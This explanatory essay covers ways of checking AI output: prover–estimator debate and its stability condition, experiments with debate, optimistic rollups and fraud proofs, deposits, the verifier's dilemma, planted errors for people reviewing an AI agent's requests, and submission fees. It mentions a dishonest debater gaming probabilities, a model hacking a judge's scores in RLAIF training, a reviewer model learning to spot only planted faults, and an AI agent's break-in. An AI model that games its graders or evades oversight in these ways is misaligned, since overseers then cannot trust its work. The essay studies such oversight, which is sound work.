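The stability condition concerns how much a conclusion depends on its parts. Suppose that each subclaim, considered by itself, has at most a chance ε (epsilon) of being wrong. The step from the subclaims to the conclusion is *ρ-stable* if

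chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

for every value of ε, however the errors are linked.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and 66 of 99 do. Overturning that majority would take 17 mistaken studies among the 66. If 17 were chosen at random and reversed, each of the 66 would have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly be wrong. The conclusion would be about four times as likely to be wrong as any one of those studies, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, reversing one is enough, and ρ is 50. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

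An honest prover needs stability because the estimator may be dishonest. Suppose all 10,000 steps of an argument are true and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can say that the conclusion is false and then give each of the first ten subclaims a 90 percent chance of being true. An honest estimator gave the same probabilities to the subclaims of the false argument. Each probability is only slightly wrong, so the honest prover also earns almost nothing.

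An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. That definition used *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition limits changes in *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true considered by itself. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

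The difference matters when errors are linked. Suppose each of the 66 favourable studies has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least 17 are wrong is about one in 5,000. But if 17 of the studies relied on the same instrument, and it had a 10 percent chance of being faulty, the majority has a 10 percent chance of being overturned. Looking at each of those 17 studies alone would not reveal which case applies, so a condition stated in marginal probabilities has to allow for both.

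### The arguments it turns away

In prover–estimator debate, the judge will reject a true claim if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable, even though both models may have correctly identified the claim as true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol needs stability only so that true claims can win; false claims still lose without it. The protocol therefore allows more false rejections in order to reduce false acceptances.

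They argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements. This is convincing for the kind of question they have in mind, because small doubts add up, as they do in a safety case. It is less convincing for a mathematical proof, where every step matters but each can be certain. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for fuzzier subclaims.

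A prover needs only one stable argument, so it can sometimes avoid the problem by gathering more evidence. For example, a coding model whose argument depends on one doubtful test could add several overlapping tests. But some facts can be supported in only one way. If a program is secure only because none of its 10,000 access checks has a hole, any argument that it is secure fails if it is wrong about a single check, however the argument is arranged.

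### Letting the challenger object to a fragile argument

In October 2026 four of the same researchers published a simpler protocol that lets one model object to the other's argument because it is fragile. As Li and colleagues describe it, the first model, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. The second, Bob, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter most to the conclusion, and the process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

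Even if Bob doesn't know which subclaims are false, each debate catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d if she is lying about the original claim. With a limit ρ of 4 and a depth d of four levels, that probability is one in 256, so about 770 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once. If each claim had 99 parts, reading the whole argument would mean checking about 96 million subclaims at the lowest level. The guarantee applies to each question separately, which is stronger than a guarantee about the average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

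Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking yes-or-no questions. For an argument with a sensitivity of at least 4 at each of four levels, being right 95 percent of the time requires at least 230 human judgements. A designer can therefore admit more delicate arguments by raising the limit on ρ, but this requires more checking.

These results assume that the human judge answers the final questions correctly. If the judge wrongly rejected one true subclaim in 100, an honest Alice would lose about eight of the 770 debates, while a lie might cause as few as three losses. A single loss would therefore no longer prove that she had lied. Barnes and Christiano had a similar problem in their physics debates, where the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a final step for the honest side to win.

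### Rules of evidence for debaters

Courts also exclude some true and relevant evidence because the people deciding the case may misjudge it. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is admissible by default, with many exceptions. One of these, Rule 403, lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The stability condition similarly keeps out arguments that may be true but that the judge has no good way to weigh.

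Designers of debates could borrow the approach for other kinds of misleading argument, either by training models not to use them or by having a mediator remove them before the judge sees them. Lawyers have centuries of trial experience with what misleads a jury, but some rules of evidence have other purposes. Attorney-client privilege, for instance, protects what clients tell their lawyers, even if that keeps the truth from a court.

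Michael and colleagues compare debate with trials. Critics of adversarial trials complain that the side with more money or a better lawyer has an advantage. Using the same model on both sides would remove most of that imbalance. But it wouldn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because two equally able debaters may both be unable to find the flaw in an argument.

### What experiments have tested

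Most experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge choose the right answer. In Irving and colleagues' first test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent when two opponents chose the pixels to support rival answers. The opponents could not lie about a pixel, which makes this much easier to judge than a debate in words.

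Results with language models have been mixed. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate was no better than a single adviser, partly because the model was poor at choosing quotations and at arguing for wrong answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped with newer models, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model therefore can't assume that results from people still apply.

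Training models to debate has also become more successful. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judge accuracy, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with another model as judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate training could reduce this problem, which is encouraging because the judge could be exploited in the same kind of way as other automated graders.

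None of these results shows that debate can handle obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues did not find them a significant problem, but their debates averaged about 1,000 words and were about stories that both debaters could reread. Under these conditions, someone who looks for a flaw in an argument can usually find it.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover–estimator debate using questions about long passages. Their models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent in the smallest model, and its probabilities did not improve reliably. The prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 percent.

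Guan and Hou conclude that there is a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training teaches. Their evidence is too limited to establish that, since larger models might at least produce coherent subclaims. They also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend getting the training to work on ordinary questions before testing it on deep arguments whose errors are hard to find.

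## Challenge periods, deposits and random checks

A debate can narrow a long argument to one step, but a person still has to judge that step. If two computers disagree about a calculation, a referee can rerun the disputed step. Blockchain designers have built systems on this idea, with large sums of money at stake.

A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly. Ethereum, one of the largest, can run programs, but this is slow and expensive because many computers repeat each calculation. Networks called *rollups* do the calculations elsewhere and post the results to Ethereum, which needs a rule for accepting results it has not computed.

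### Accepting results with and without proof

An *optimistic* rollup accepts results unless someone refutes them. According to ethereum.org's guide *Optimistic Rollups*, an operator puts down a deposit and posts a result, which anyone can challenge for about seven days. If nobody does, the result becomes final. If a challenge succeeds, the network reverses the result and the operator loses the deposit.

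A *validity-proof* scheme accepts a result only if it comes with a cryptographic proof that the operator did the calculation correctly. These proofs are often *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can also keep the inputs private.

The optimistic scheme adds almost no computing to a calculation, but users must wait a week for their money and somebody has to watch for errors. A validity proof removes the need for watchers and a challenge period, but producing one can take far more computing than the calculation itself.

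Some users of optimistic rollups pay a fee to avoid the week-long wait for a withdrawal. A lender reruns the calculation, sees that the withdrawal is valid, and pays the user at once. The delay therefore mainly burdens people who have no independent check.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose a provider and a challenger run the same program of a million steps and get different results. They compare their results after step 500,000. If these match, the first difference is in the second half of the program; otherwise it is in the first half. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after about 20 comparisons they reach a single step, which the referee reruns. Neither side can change its earlier results during the dispute, because each has published short digital fingerprints of them. A side that misses a deadline loses the dispute.

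*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AI models. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses it for customers who hire two or more providers to train or run a model. If the providers' results differ, the referee finds the training step where they first diverged, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. Rerunning that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The customer is sure to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them are dishonest, the referee will choose one of their wrong results.

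Honest providers can also get slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c may differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order. On an A100, a common AI chip, the software made an 8-billion-parameter model take 98 percent longer to run and 126 percent longer to fine-tune. Since two providers do the work, running the model takes about four times as much computing as usual.

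In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) allow small differences instead. They measured how much each operation's results normally vary across four types of chip, and the challenger can object only to larger differences. The method adds 0.3 percent to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model. For the four models they tested, narrowing a dispute takes the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as an ordinary run.

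The tolerance acts as a standard of proof. If it is too tight, honest providers lose their deposits, and if it is too loose, dishonest ones can make changes without being caught. With the measured tolerances, Yao and colleagues found no false alarms and could not change a model's output without being detected. With looser limits based on the worst possible rounding error, up to 2.4 percent of their attacks on a language model succeeded.

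### What a validity proof costs

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares reported proving times for zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations. One system takes over 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a 2,048-token prompt correctly. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. But the company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip. That is about 20 times the first system's speed, for a model more than twice the size, though the two used different hardware and settings. If other systems reach similar speeds, there will be much less reason to accept a challenge period.

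One compromise is to produce a validity proof only after a challenge, which Coutinho and Teixeira (2025) discuss in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another, a spot check on one path through a neural network. The check takes the provider milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A spot check may miss the part where a provider cheated, so the provider also needs to face a penalty if it is caught.

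Even a full proof shows only that the provider ran the stated model on the stated input. This helps a customer who suspects the provider of substituting a smaller model, but it doesn't show that the answer is true. A correctly run model can still output a citation to a court case that doesn't exist.

### How large a deposit should be

Suppose a provider gains G by cheating. Checkers catch the cheating with probability q, and the provider then loses both the gain and a deposit D. Cheating is worth, on average,

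(1 − q)G − qD

Honesty pays if this is below zero, which means that

D > G(1 − q)/q

The deposit rises steeply as checks become rarer:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | G |
| 20% | 4G |
| 5% | 19G |
| 1% | 99G |

A provider that runs a cheaper model keeps the electricity savings, G, even if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is q, the deposit must exceed G/q to deter this, or 20G when q is 5 percent.

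False alarms raise the required deposit further. In Yao and colleagues' version of the formula, the deposit must exceed G/(q − e), where e is the chance that the system wrongly punishes an honest provider. If q is 5 percent and e is 1 percent, the deposit must exceed 25G. Honest providers would then lose an average of at least 0.25G per job to mistaken penalties, and would have to charge customers more to stay in business.

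The formula also assumes that cheats want to profit, but some may only want to cause trouble. Arbitrum, a large optimistic rollup, therefore bases its deposit on the harm a false claim could do. A dispute can delay all withdrawals by another week. In October 2024, Arbitrum's users had about $3.4 billion in the system. At an annual return of 5 percent, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.3 million. Arbitrum recommended a deposit of 3,600 ether, then worth about $9 million.

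### Why checkers stop checking

A deposit deters cheating only if somebody checks. Let k be the cost of a check, r the reward for finding an error, and e now the share of results that are wrong. A check is worth er − k on average, so checkers who care only about money will stop once

e < k/r

If a check costs $1 and finding an error pays $200, checkers lose money when fewer than one result in 200 is wrong, so they stop. A deposit that makes cheating rare removes the reason to check, and cheating becomes profitable again. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015) named this the *verifier's dilemma*. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a forum post summarising the computer scientist's argument, compares it to policing: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police."

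Checkers may also lose money if an error gets through. Conway and colleagues call this loss L, and in their model, checkers stop checking when errors are rarer than k/(r + L). Arbitrum pays nothing for routine checking and relies on this motive instead, since many of its users have money in the system.

A larger deposit may not reduce cheating. Raising it from 19G to 39G lowers the share of cheats that must be caught to deter cheating from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. But in Conway and colleagues' model, checkers respond by checking less, and the rate of cheating settles at k/(r + L) as before. To reduce cheating, the designer has to make checks cheaper or give checkers more to gain or lose.

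Giving successful challengers the whole forfeited deposit would increase r, but a cheat who expects a challenge could then have a friend challenge first and return the money. Ethereum.org's guide describes destroying part of the deposit to prevent this. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, the people who put up money to fight a false claim get their deposits back and share only 1 percent of what the cheat forfeits.

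Adding checkers helps less than it seems to. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9 percent. But honest checkers can leave the work to each other. If each of the ten independently checks 10 percent of results, 35 percent of results go unchecked.

Random audits are more dependable. Yao and colleagues' system can send a fixed share of results to auditors and pay the auditors from users' fees even if they find nothing wrong. The chance of an audit then stays the same however rare cheating becomes. But an auditor who expects no errors may still collect the fee without checking the results carefully.

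### Planted errors

One way to keep checkers alert is to add errors for them to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2019), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe how a system called Truebit would do this:

1. The provider prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a fingerprint of each.
2. A random draw, whose result only the provider can see, determines which answer to submit. About one task in 1,000 gets the wrong one.
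3. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer.
4. If someone challenges a planted error, the provider reveals the right answer. The customer receives it, and the challenger wins a large prize.

If a check costs $1 and there is one planted error per 1,000 tasks, a prize of more than $1,000 for finding it makes checking worthwhile even if no provider ever cheats. Customers pay for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated would have to be 500 to 5,000 percent. A task that cost $1 to compute would then cost the customer between $6 and $51.

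Such rare prizes also make checkers' pay erratic. Someone who checked 1,000 tasks would have a 37 percent chance of encountering no planted errors and earning nothing. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes instead that several providers each submit their own answer.

Conway and colleagues avoid wrong answers altogether with an *attention challenge*. Before the provider reveals the result, the system selects some checkers at random and fines any who cannot show that they have computed it. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and the system selects each checker once in 1,000 tasks, a fine of just over $1 makes checking cheaper than risking the fine. The method requires an exact answer that every honest checker would reach, so it would not work for reviewers of essays or legal advice.

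Planted errors need only a fault the organiser knows about, so they are easier to use for overseeing AI. Suppose a company pays people to review an AI agent's requests, each review takes 50 cents' worth of effort, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer paid only for catching dangerous requests would need $5,000 per catch. If the company also plants one harmless imitation in every 50 requests, $25 per catch is enough. The company also learns what share of the imitations its reviewers catch.

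A lazy reviewer could reject everything and collect every bonus, so the company would have to deduct more than 51 cents for each wrong rejection. The imitations must also resemble real dangers, or reviewers will learn to spot only the imitations. A model used as a reviewer could learn to do the same, particularly if its training rewards it for finding planted faults.

### Applying deposits to AI systems

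An AI model has no money to forfeit, so the deposit has to come from its developer or from whoever submits its output. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, already offers a similar guarantee. Its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers double the cost of any submission that the company's checks identify as coming from an AI agent. But researchers get nothing if those checks miss an agent. A deposit is a better guarantee if someone other than its owner decides when it is forfeited.

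The deposit formula is about deliberate cheating, but many people who submit faulty AI output don't know it is faulty. A deposit can still encourage them to take care. Suppose testing a patch costs $5 and reduces the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the project finds half of all faults. Testing then lowers the submitter's chance of losing the deposit by four percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the deposit exceeds $125.

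The deposit needed to deter a provider from cheating can be much smaller than the amount needed to compensate a victim. If a provider saves $1 by running a cheaper model and customers catch half of such substitutions, the risk of losing a deposit of just over $2 is enough to deter it. But that deposit would cover almost none of the loss if the cheaper model's bad advice lost a customer $10,000.

Many disputes about AI output, such as whether an essay deserves six marks or a safety case is convincing, also have no step that a referee can rerun. Running the same model again doesn't help, because both runs are likely to contain the same mistake. Even when the dispute is about computation, the challenger usually needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which many companies keep secret. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) adds that reproducing the computation could expose users'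 private prompts.

A challenge period works well for rollups because withdrawals can wait a week. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain can't wait that long, so a later challenge can only settle who pays for any harm.

The affected person may also not know there is anything to challenge. Yao and colleagues note that users can't see which model a provider ran, and a rejected job applicant may not know that AI ranked the candidates. If a seven-day challenge period had started when the OpenAI agent broke in, it would have ended almost eleven weeks before the Australian agency knew of the break-in. The period should therefore start when the affected person receives notice and enough information to object. Some random audits are still necessary because they don't depend on complaints.

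### Fees and newcomers

A deposit can also discourage careless submissions before anyone has to check them. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen suggests requiring a deposit of about $100 from anyone who reports a security flaw for a reward. The project would refund anyone who reported in good faith, even if they were mistaken.

Suppose instead that the project keeps the $100 deposit for every invalid report and pays $1,000 for a valid one. Someone whose report has a 1 percent chance of being valid would on average earn $10 in rewards and lose $99 in deposits, so they wouldn't send it. Someone with a 50 percent chance would on average earn $500 and lose $50. A report breaks even at about a 9 percent chance of being valid.

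The same deposit works badly for a project that pays no rewards, as is now the case with curl. A volunteer who was 90 percent sure of a flaw would lose $10 on average by reporting it. Cohen's refund rule would protect the volunteer, but someone would have to decide which reports are earnest, and reporters may dispute those decisions too. If this causes too many arguments, Cohen would settle for a fee.

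Fees also exclude people who can't afford them. A business that sends hundreds of AI-generated reports can treat lost deposits as an expense, while a student who has found one serious flaw may not have $100. ConJunction's *Submission Fees Are Coming* (2026) makes a similar objection to the fees of $75 to $150 per article announced by the journal California Management Review, which cited the growth in submissions due to AI. Researchers at wealthy universities will hardly notice the fee, but others will. ConJunction would prefer a limit on how many articles each author can submit.

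Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv had doubled in two years when arXiv set its monthly limit. A limit costs poor authors nothing, but Gooding (2026) describes a debate over whether the limit should apply to everyone.

A fee can be designed to spare most newcomers. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) charged $100 for each paper submitted to this AI conference but waived the fee for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else. The proceeds pay for reviewer benefits, such as cheaper registration. The waiver is less useful to students whose supervisors are named on several submissions.

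Charging challengers has the same drawback, as with Texas's $50 fee for an unsuccessful re-mark. Arbitrum lets anyone check its results for free, but disputing a false one requires hundreds of ether. So it lets strangers pool their money to back the result they believe is correct, and refunds them if they win.

Software projects could let newcomers submit for free and ask for a deposit only after a careless report. This fails if people can avoid the deposit by opening a new account, as curl found with its bans. A commenter on Stenberg's blog suggested that an established contributor could vouch for a newcomer instead. The newcomer would then need no money, and the established contributor would have a reason to look at the report before the maintainers do.
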